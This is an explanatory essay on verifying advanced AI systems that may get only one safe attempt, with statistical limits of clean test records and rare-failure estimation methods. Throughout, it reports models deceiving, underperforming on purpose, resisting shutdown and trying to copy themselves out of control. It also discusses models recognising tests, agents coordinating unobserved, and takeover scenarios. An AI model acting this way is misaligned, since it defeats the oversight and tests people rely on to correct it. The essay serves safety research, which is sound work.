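# Verifying advanced AI systems when they cannot be made safe by trial and error

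## Why advanced AI might allow only one attempt

Verifying an AI system means producing evidence that it has a stated safety property, such as letting its operators switch it off or not helping a stranger make a weapon. With most technologies, most of this evidence comes from use, as people run what they have built, see where it breaks and fix it. Some researchers doubt that this can work for AI systems far more capable than people, because a serious enough failure might leave nobody able to fix anything. A deployment is one-shot if such a failure would prevent any later correction, and the evidence that it is safe has to exist before it begins.

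### What iteration needs

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend), describes the ordinary engineering method in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers try a design, see what goes wrong, and change it until it works. If a toaster scorches its own casing, for example, customers return a few, and the maker opens them up, finds the heating element too close to the plastic, and moves it. The maker doesn't need a theory of toasters good enough to predict the fault. Iteration works when engineers can survive a failure, notice it, and fix it, and any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

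Trial and error works only if the people who need to learn from a failure survive it. After a fatal air crash, investigators can still look for the cause, and manufacturers and airlines can act on what they find. A country that loses a war for its existence may be unable to use what it learned. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of the Maginot Line, which France began building in 1929 based on the lessons of the First World War. French generals expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France was defeated before it could apply the lessons of its mistake.

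Most of Wentworth's essay concerns failures that go unnoticed. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard, so they stop reporting errors and the program fails silently. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the highly rated ones, has the same defect, because it fixes some faults but selects for those that raters overlook. Other faults take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. Faults can also go unnoticed because nobody asks about them. In another example, a man has an AI design a cheap fusion generator for his garage, and it works, but he never thinks to ask whether the design can easily be converted into a bomb.

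By the time anyone asks, the plans are online and nobody can withdraw them, so the generator also fails the test of repair. A repair channel can also break. A software update to NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars disabled the antenna pointing that all further updates depended on. Unlike a toaster or a lander, a capable AI system might also resist repair.

### The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky applies all this to artificial superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence well beyond the human level. His argument, without its many polemics, is roughly as follows.

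1. At some point there will be enough machine capability in the world to kill or permanently overpower humanity, if it turns against people or something else goes badly wrong.
2. After a sufficiently severe failure at that point, nobody gets to try again.
3. So every experiment that people can count on surviving takes place on systems that could not yet overpower them.
4. Whatever people learn from those experiments has to hold for systems that could, under conditions that have changed.

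He expects anything vastly smarter than humanity to be dangerous by default, and defends that view at length elsewhere. He grants that plenty of mistakes with a superintelligence would be minor, but argues that a project can allow many tries at its parts and only one as a whole. A shoe company can redesign its shoe as often as it likes and still get only one launch before the money or the staff run out. He applies the same reasoning to plans for containing a failure, such as relying on several superintelligent systems to hold one another in check. He thinks this scheme is very bad, but whatever its merits, nobody could try another if it failed, so it is part of the single attempt.

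Because a failure would be dangerous and irreversible, nobody can safely run the full test. It is harder to tell whether lessons from safe tests carry over to dangerous use. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use a distribution shift, and one is unavoidable here because only the tests are safe. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can handle a billion. Even if the person hasn't changed, they may behave differently with the larger sum because they can work out which one is worth stealing. Similarly, a weaker AI system that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not overpower anyone, so its good conduct may reflect its poor chances of success more than its aims.

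A model may also detect that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. One commenter below the essay compares this to a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is always set to "test" on the ground and changes only when astronauts are aboard. Many other computations depend on that variable, and nobody can read the code. Ordinary rockets have no such variable, so a dummy of the right weight can stand in for an astronaut.

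Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experiments teach something and that a theory short of mathematical perfection could be enough, although critics have often read him as denying both. NASA lost its Mars Observer probe despite earlier missions, ground tests and a nearly exact knowledge of the physics. He says the engineers had not learned enough; with less experience, the probe would have failed sooner. His argument also doesn't require a takeover to be instantaneous. The German army crossed the French border one battalion after another, but France still had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the next.

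If one grants the danger, the premises establish that humanity faces a test it cannot fully rehearse, but not how likely it is to fail. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand the inner workings of their models far less well than NASA understood space, and that the step from today's systems to superintelligence is far larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to a flight to Mars. Both comparisons seem fair, but neither gives a probability of failure, and one reader objected in a comment below the essay that nothing in it could determine how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones.

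### Which attempts are critical

In 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, analyzed the phrase in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that in one sense, almost everything is a critical try. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that the bottle contains no deadly poison, because anyone who is wrong about that can't learn from the error. A mistake can be final and still be very improbable, which is why people drink anyway.

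Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough. He suspects that the core of the worry about AI is that no such settings exist, which is a separate claim that needs its own support. In a footnote, he adds that developers may be unsure whether a system is scheming, that is, feigning good behaviour in order to gain power later. Even if their training did not produce scheming and there was nothing to repair, they would still be taking an unacceptable risk, because they could not tell.

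Carlsmith defines the "critical" moment as the point when AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which roughly means that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, safety depends on what the systems choose to do and no longer on limits to what they can do. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

| Form of advantage | What would have to happen | How hard Carlsmith thinks it is to avoid |
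|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
| Coordination | A set of agents act together to take over | Harder, since people will probably use other AI agents to restrain each one |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, since cutting the agents off from one another does not prevent it |
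| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term form, since people have time to notice and correct each case |

Only the unilateral form leaves strictly one attempt, because one bad choice by one system is enough. A group of agents with a coordination advantage is nearly as dangerous once its members can communicate unobserved. Until then, the people overseeing them can work on the channels between them and may discover a botched conspiracy. With short-term correlation, the danger depends on whether people can respond to one failure before the next occurs. A war or natural disaster might give many agents the same opening at once, or one agent's visible bid for power might prompt the rest to join in. If people need months to deal with one escaped system and the next escapes within days, they effectively have a single attempt.

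By contrast, failures that are correlated over the long term happen one at a time, so people can survive each one and keep noticing and fixing problems. This becomes a one-shot problem only if nobody notices the failures, as with leaded petrol. People can therefore partly choose how many one-shot deployments they face, and Carlsmith argues for arranging things so that no single AI system is ever in a position to take over.

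The threshold will probably not be sharp. Developers may build a series of systems, each slightly more likely than the last to succeed if it attempted a takeover, without knowing which was the first critical try. Carlsmith also expects many near-term arguments for safety to rest on the claim that a system could not do some dangerous thing even if it tried. Relying on such a claim is also a critical try, because developers have to be right about it the first time.

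The commenter who discussed the space capsule draws a simpler distinction, between "first" and "critical" attempts. An attempt is critical if its failure would be unacceptable. Whether it is a first attempt is a matter of degree. Launching the first rocket to leave the atmosphere is much more of a first than launching a capsule identical to ten that have flown safely. Developers can make an attempt less of a first by running realistic tests in closely similar situations, provided that the model cannot tell it is being tested. They can make the attempt less critical by adding monitoring and layers of redundancy.

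### How much carries over

The best-known reply to Yudkowsky is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try, but he denies that little can be learned before it and accuses Yudkowsky of treating the first claim as if it implied the second. He writes that researchers can already get feedback by working on toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding models that they cannot yet meet, and theoretical questions they cannot yet answer. He says they can also study deception in advance. He adds that training that rewards impressive work selects against systems that hide their abilities, so a system able to do something drastic will have had predecessors that openly did something slightly less drastic.

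Christiano also disputes the size of the shift, because developers keep training a system as its abilities grow rather than training it at a low level of intelligence and then switching it to a high one. Yudkowsky's remark about the battalions is a partial answer. Gradual change helps only if people have enough time between steps to see a problem, understand it and rebuild. Even an ability that grows smoothly can, at some point, give a system an option it never had before.

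Christiano is as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about whether commercial pressure will get alignment solved in time. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving it, so commercial failures will not force anyone to do so. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem not much harder. Developers may have an opportunity to learn before the critical try and not use it.

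Sam Marks pointed out in a 2022 comment on Christiano's list that AI systems may behave deceptively before they can do it well, which would give researchers some failures to iterate on. Later events have partly borne him out. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith lists deception, deliberate underperformance, resistance to shutdown and attempts by models to copy themselves out of their developers' control, mostly in pursuit of goals that a person can easily recognise. Researchers saw these behaviours because the models were clumsy at them. But if developers train on each incident until no more appear, they may have removed the deception or only the clumsiness, and, as with Wentworth's dashboard, they would see no incidents in either case.

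*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides the inputs a system can meet into safe ones, on which developers can test it, and dangerous ones, which offer it a real option of escaping control. Good behaviour has to extend from safe inputs to dangerous ones without a trial, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Even on safe inputs, people may be unable to judge the behaviour, or may be able to judge it but unable to produce the behaviour they want. Some inputs cannot be tested because they do not exist yet, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. The model may be working against the tests, and its internal workings are largely opaque. The set of safe inputs also shrinks as abilities grow, because a system skilled enough at manipulation is dangerous in an ordinary conversation.

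Carlsmith also sees many reasons to think the first attempt could succeed. A system has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every conceivable one. Developers can run a model through an enormous range of situations at computer speed, isolate the features that trigger bad behaviour and watch how each change in training affects it, which psychologists cannot do with people. Success at the first leap would also be evidence that later leaps will succeed, though each of those is a critical try too. In the later essay, Carlsmith argues that the good behaviour of current models extends fairly well, though imperfectly, to unfamiliar inputs, and he criticises pessimists who count every strange failure as evidence but ignore the successes. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to turn down power.

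Successes of that kind are weak evidence about the case that matters, because a model that behaves well on an unfamiliar but harmless task has not turned down a chance to do harm. They are still evidence against the idea that training produces good behaviour only on the examples it used. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) examines whether developers who start with a system that accepts correction in familiar settings could reach one that accepts it everywhere by careful iteration. Its author does not rule this out, but thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

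Marks restated his position below Yudkowsky's essay in 2026, and his version makes it easiest to see what the two sides disagree about. At each level of AI capability there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. Preparation with weaker systems changes that probability: research on them, hardening the world's defences, and using the systems themselves as research labour. How much it changes depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. The sequence ends in catastrophe or in AI systems that can be trusted to handle the rest. If p₁ is the probability of catastrophe at the first dangerous level, p₂ the probability at the next for a humanity that has got that far, and so on for n levels, then the overall risk is

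1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If the chance of failure is one third at each of two levels, the chance of failing at least once is 1 − (2/3)², or 5/9, which is more than half. The commenter with the capsule uses this example. That commenter's personal estimates are about a two-thirds chance of success for a single critical try, made with the usual optimism of people about their own projects, and an 80 or 90 per cent chance of failure if companies race one another through several such tries with their present understanding of AI.

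Marks and Yudkowsky could both accept the formula. Marks expects preparation to lower the terms substantially, and complains that Yudkowsky doesn't address the most plausible reasons for expecting this in his writing. Yudkowsky expects that some important difference between the weaker and stronger systems will remain despite the preparation, and that one may be enough to cause failure. By way of comparison, another commenter says that if Alice asks whether the paintings will sell for enough to cover the rent, telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question. The two sides disagree about how much of what is learned from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones, and neither has measured it. Measuring it would require testing how well findings on weaker models predict the behaviour of stronger ones, and even a good record of prediction would cover only models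 that could not yet overpower anyone.

### Verification, validation and testing

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and observing what it does. Verification includes testing and any other way of producing evidence that a system has a stated safety property, such as mathematical proof or inspection of the system's internals. It requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation means checking whether the specification was the right one. Suppose a developer specifies that a model must refuse requests for a nerve agent recipe, then verifies this by testing it on thousands of differently worded requests, all of which it refuses. Validation would mean checking whether refusal protects anyone if a patient user can collect the recipe in harmless-looking pieces. Wentworth thinks validation is the deeper problem with AI, because engineers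 in other fields mostly know what they want, while working that out is a central part of the problem in alignment.

Many of the most important safety properties are absences, such as having no hidden objective or no disposition to seize power when the chance comes. It is hard to show that a system lacks a property, because one observed case refutes the claim and no number of clean observations fully proves it.

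Christiano holds that in virtually every field, checking a piece of work is much easier than producing it. Wentworth offers a counterexample in which a medieval lord watches an enemy technologist pour water through a heap of dung and mix the product with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets the enemy see from afar. The lord cannot tell which is right unless he learns far more chemistry or makes the explosive himself. Anyone who knew chemistry could check easily. Christiano's claim is most convincing where the checker already has the knowledge and tools, which somebody has to supply.

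Verification capacity consists of the people, tools, access to systems, computing power and rules that a society needs to produce and judge such evidence. This capacity takes time to build. A verification method's lead time runs from the day people start building it to the day they can rely on it.

The available methods differ considerably, but the same questions apply to all of them. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known fault, to test whether a method finds it. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

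A verification method should be judged by the claim it supports, the assumptions behind its evidence, and the time it needs to become reliable. "Testers saw no deception in ten thousand runs" is a much weaker claim than "this model will not deceive its operators", and a developer may be tempted to act as if the stronger claim were true while reporting only the weaker one. The evidence may depend on the tests resembling real use, on the model not recognising them as tests, or on the specification being complete, and each of these assumptions needs its own support. If a method needs five years to become reliable and the system it was meant for goes into use in two, the developer has to either delay deployment or go ahead without that evidence.

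## How much safety a clean test record can show

Testers often run a model thousands of times on inputs that could bring out a dangerous behaviour and never see it. The developer would then like to claim that the model lacks the behaviour altogether (an absence claim). Statistical methods can estimate how strongly the clean record supports that claim, but the estimate depends on how the testers chose their trials, and its most important assumption is false in a one-shot deployment.

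### The bound from clean trials

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at luck of one in twenty and solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trials, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a hundred, meaning that if the true rate were above that bound, 300 clean trials would occur less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely the various rates were before the test.

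Three million clean trials lower the bound to one in a million. If people then use the model a billion times, the record is still compatible with about 1,000 failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average.

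A developer can tolerate 1,000 failures if each is a rude reply, but in a one-shot deployment a single failure may be too many. The developer then has to bound the chance of any failure across all N uses, which is roughly N × p when that product is small, where p is the chance of failure per use. Keeping it below 1 per cent requires p to be below 0.01/N, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 × N clean trials, or 300 trials for every use in deployment.

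The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that every failure is detected, and either assumption can fail without anyone noticing. If a script builds three million conversations from 300 templates, and the model responds only to the template, the testers have run something closer to 300 trials, and the bound is one in a hundred. If the judge who grades the outputs catches only a fraction d of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(nd).

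AI companies increasingly use models to judge other models' answers. Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that such a judge may pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Anthropic also recommends treating a whole simulated conversation as one trial and failing the model if it answers inappropriately at any point, because a model may refuse a request at first and give in after several follow-up questions. A million single-question tests without a failure are therefore weak evidence of the failure rate per conversation.

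### What engineers found with aircraft software

Engineers of safety-critical software met this limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure had to be one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Running several copies at once shortens the wait for the first failure.

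| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A test that stops at the first failure is the shortest possible, but it gives a very poor estimate. Butler and Finelli say that such systems are usually too expensive for more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could repair a program during testing and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, programmers had removed bugs from a program one at a time, and its failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it. They estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would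 take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the estimated testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line holds at failure rates far below any that the programmers observed.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what a person who begins in complete ignorance should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it survives another t hours is

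t₀ / (t₀ + t),

so there are even odds that it will run for as long again as it already has. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours has to watch a billion failure-free hours first. They also consider a tester who brings some prior belief and can afford only a thousand hours. To end up with even odds of a million hours, this tester must essentially have believed in them before the test began.

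Even at the required rate of one failure in a billion hours, a critical system has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years. An aircraft usually has many critical systems.

Fixing a fault also makes the earlier test record less informative. Each attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the program for a long time again. The problem is worse for AI models, because retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to the fault that prompted it. A developer who retrains a model after a failure can't simply add the old clean trials to the new ones.

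A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, even if the eleventh product is of the same kind as the first ten. A company whose first ten models caused no disaster is in this position at best, since the eleventh will be more capable.

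The numbers in the table are less forbidding for AI than for aircraft because a model is much easier to copy than a flight computer. A developer who could run ten million copies of a program at once would cut the wait from a million years to 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and say that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the simulation then matter more, including whether the test equipment behaves like the real environment and whether the procedure for marking answers right or wrong is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini still think their basic message holds. More computing power allows more trials, but the value of those trials depends on how closely they resemble real use.

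### Forecasting from near misses

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how likely the model was to fail on each query. A single refusal looks the same whether the model would never comply with the request or would comply once in a thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They estimate this for each query in a small test set, then extrapolate from the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

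They first turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out the small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the upper end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. For the shape that Jones and colleagues expect here, called the Gumbel, the score that only one query in n exceeds rises in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can see how much worse the top 0.1 per cent is than the top 1 per cent, and project the worst query in 100,000.

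Their main experiment used 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 per cent did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about fifty, so the forecasts that missed must have missed badly. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the Gumbel method.

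Jones and colleagues ran a similar experiment on misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives to a model), then forecast how likely the tested model was to choose a misaligned action under the worst of them. The average error was only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the tests were multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that a model's answers to those may not match what it does in open-ended work.

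The method also gives the risk of at least one bad output across a set of queries that each produce one answer. If p is a query's probability of producing a bad output, this risk is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries. With many queries, it can be high even when every p is small.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. Angell and colleagues avoid this problem with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, adding a vector to the model's internal activations so that it refuses less. They then draw answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version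 is a thousand times as likely to give some harmful answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. The average weight over all the answers, with harmless ones counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate.

Testing one reply per request can miss harmful answers that appear when the request is repeated. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with safety training, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely reply. When researchers asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. Nobody used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards.

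With 500 to 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original. But this comparison can check the method only where failures are common enough to appear in 10,000 samples. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 clean answers are not enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in ten thousand from one in a billion, and the researchers left out the queries for which brute force found no failures. Some of their estimates are as low as one in 200 billion, and readers have to trust the technique for those. The estimates would also be wrong if the steered model failed in different ways from the original, because the samples would then miss the failures that matter.

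Their most worrying result is that rewording a request can greatly change the risk of failure. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4's estimated probability of failure was about one in a million for one question about spreading xenophobia, but 19 per cent for the worst paraphrase of it. A clean record on one wording is therefore very little evidence that another is safe. The risk was more predictable over a whole set of paraphrases, where estimates from 30 per cent of the queries gave a good forecast of the highest risk among the other 70 per cent.

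All this work used single questions and models that do not reason at length before answering. The importance sampling also requires access to a model's weights. Jones and colleagues never forecast over more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would have meant generating millions of queries or more. They hope the line stays straight beyond that range.

### Estimating failures from a model's internals

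Importance sampling works only if a person or an altered model can produce the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center look for ways to estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that causes it. They chose a problem small enough to have a known answer. They fed random strings of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to language models with one, two and four layers, and asked how often each model would produce a particular token next. For each of eight kinds of random input, they ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true frequencies, and kept tokens that came up between once in a hundred thousand and once in a billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, which is too few to see most of these events even once.

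Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the token and use importance sampling to correct for the search. Another, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses only the activations just before the model chooses its output. It splits each recorded activation into two parts, one of which points towards the token, and then combines the first part of every sample with the second part of every other. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It assumes that the two parts are statistically independent, which may not be true in real models.

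The search methods did best, and all three beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the other approach because a search can fail for reasons unrelated to how rare the event is. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function that nobody can run backwards. Testers could not find an input that gives a chosen output, but they could easily estimate how often that output occurs, because hash outputs behave like random numbers. Similarly, testers might never find the hidden trigger in a model but still have good reason to think there is one.

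A follow-up paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), finds a weakness in how Wu and Hilton scored their methods. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's raw estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. Without that adjustment, the search methods often return an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they never find an input that produces them, and such an estimate is no better than a clean test record.

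Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion, for example, might become nine steps with a probability of one in ten each. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of the ones it kept, and repeats this until some of them produce the token. The estimate is the product of the proportions kept in each round. On average, the estimates were closer to the truth than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which tended to overestimate, but they varied more. Which method is better depends on which kind of error does more harm, and Parulekar and Liu accept that an audit for catastrophic risk may prefer the one that overestimates.

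Parulekar and Liu's method also makes assumptions. It needs a mathematical description of the model's typical activations, and they trace some of their worst underestimates to that description being wrong at the extremes. They used the same models as Wu and Hilton, with at most four layers, and predicted a single token. That is very different from predicting whether a frontier model will carry out a dangerous plan over several days. They mention other work from 2026 that estimates rare outputs without any sampling, but it applies to untrained networks with random weights.

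### When the trials are not drawn from use

All these methods assume that the tests and the real uses come from the same distribution. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, or even say how to measure the difference between the environments. Jones and colleagues say that they studied changes in the number of queries but not in their kind. For AI in general, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, expect that observing a model in the laboratory will not show with certainty how it behaves elsewhere or interacts with users and other models.

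A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a share s of all uses happen under conditions that the tests never reach, and that the model fails there at a rate f. Its overall failure rate is

(1 − s) × p + s × f,

and the clean record bounds only p. If one use in 100,000 falls outside the tested conditions and the model always fails there, a billion uses will include 10,000 failures that the tests gave no hint of. Running another three million tests of the same kind would halve the bound on p and leave those 10,000 failures exactly as they were.

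For most products, developers can reduce s over time. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small public trial, and monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities after release for early warning signs. In October 2026, as Kumari reports, OpenAI described testing its monitoring systems against recorded incidents as well as simulated ones, which brings some real conditions into the test. These measures depend on data from real use, and they work as long as people can survive the failures that occur during it. In a one-shot deployment, testers cannot safely run even one trial under the dangerous conditions, so n = 0 and the formula 3/n gives no bound.

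Evaluation awareness is the sharpest case, because the model itself separates the tests from the real uses. With ordinary distribution shift, the untested conditions may turn out to be harmless. A model that recognises tests and behaves well because of them will fail exactly where nobody is checking. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the trials and always behaves well on those. Only the remaining n × (1 − r) trials say anything about how it behaves when it believes the stakes are real, and the bound becomes

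3 / (n × (1 − r)).

If the model recognises 99.9 per cent of three million tests as tests, only the other 3,000 count as evidence, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound.

Nobody knows r exactly, and retraining a model after each failed test may raise it by teaching the model to tell tests from real use. Testers can count how often the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, but this gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. They can also remove the details that make a scenario look artificial and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, recognition was affecting the results, but if it doesn't, the model may still be recognising the test from the remaining details. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition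 in the model's internal activity, which doesn't depend on what the model writes. Without evidence about r, a developer can't turn a clean record into a bound on behaviour in real use, however many trials there were.

Wu and Hilton suggest using low-probability estimation to get round this. Testers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model could meet in deployment, including whatever clue would lead it to treat the situation as real. They would then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on that distribution, without having to find the clue. They would need to define catastrophe so strictly that the model could not meet the definition by accident. Nobody has shown that this works on a model of useful size, and the clue might be far rarer than one in a billion, the lowest frequency in Wu and Hilton's experiments.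 Still, the proposal addresses the right problem, because testers wouldn't have to make the model mistake a test for real deployment.

After three million clean trials, a developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that this version of the model fails less than once in a million trials, on inputs drawn in the same way and graded by the same judge. That is useful for faults that people can survive and repair, and it is good evidence against a model that misbehaves often and openly. It does not show that the model has no faults. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a failure rate is below some limit from evidence that a system has no faults, which comes from how engineers built the system and what they have proved about it. A model that would seize power at its first real opportunity could have the same clean record as one that never would, so telling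 them apart requires evidence beyond the test record.

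## Smaller models, simulations and planted faults as rehearsals

Developers who cannot risk a failure in real use can try to let failures happen under safer conditions. They can study smaller models, plant a fault in a model and look for it, run a new model through a simulation of its future work, or release it in small stages that they can still reverse. These methods let developers learn from failures and fix them, but in a system or setting that differs from the one that matters.

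### Extrapolating from smaller models

To forecast a property of a large model, researchers train several smaller ones of increasing size, measure the property in each, fit a curve and extend it to the size they plan to build. This has worked best for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. The usual curve is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ,

where p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and d is the amount of training data. Researchers fit the other five values to their measurements. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, which leaves E, the loss that no amount of scale removes.

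Small models take far less compute to train than large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, estimate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with four million. They fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on one of 268 million, about eight times the largest. The forecast was accurate, but only after they had tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With 16 or fewer, they could not fit a reliable curve. When they extended the curves much further, different samples of the same experiments gave very different forecasts. This is because a forecast for a huge model depends mostly on E, the error that would remain however large the model became, and E is hard to estimate from small models. When they compared two model designs, an assumption about E changed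 which one was forecast to do better at large sizes.

Developers also can't infer from a low loss what a model can do, let alone whether it will lie. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. One test of common sense showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another. A sudden jump is the worst case for safety because developers can't foresee it from models below the jump.

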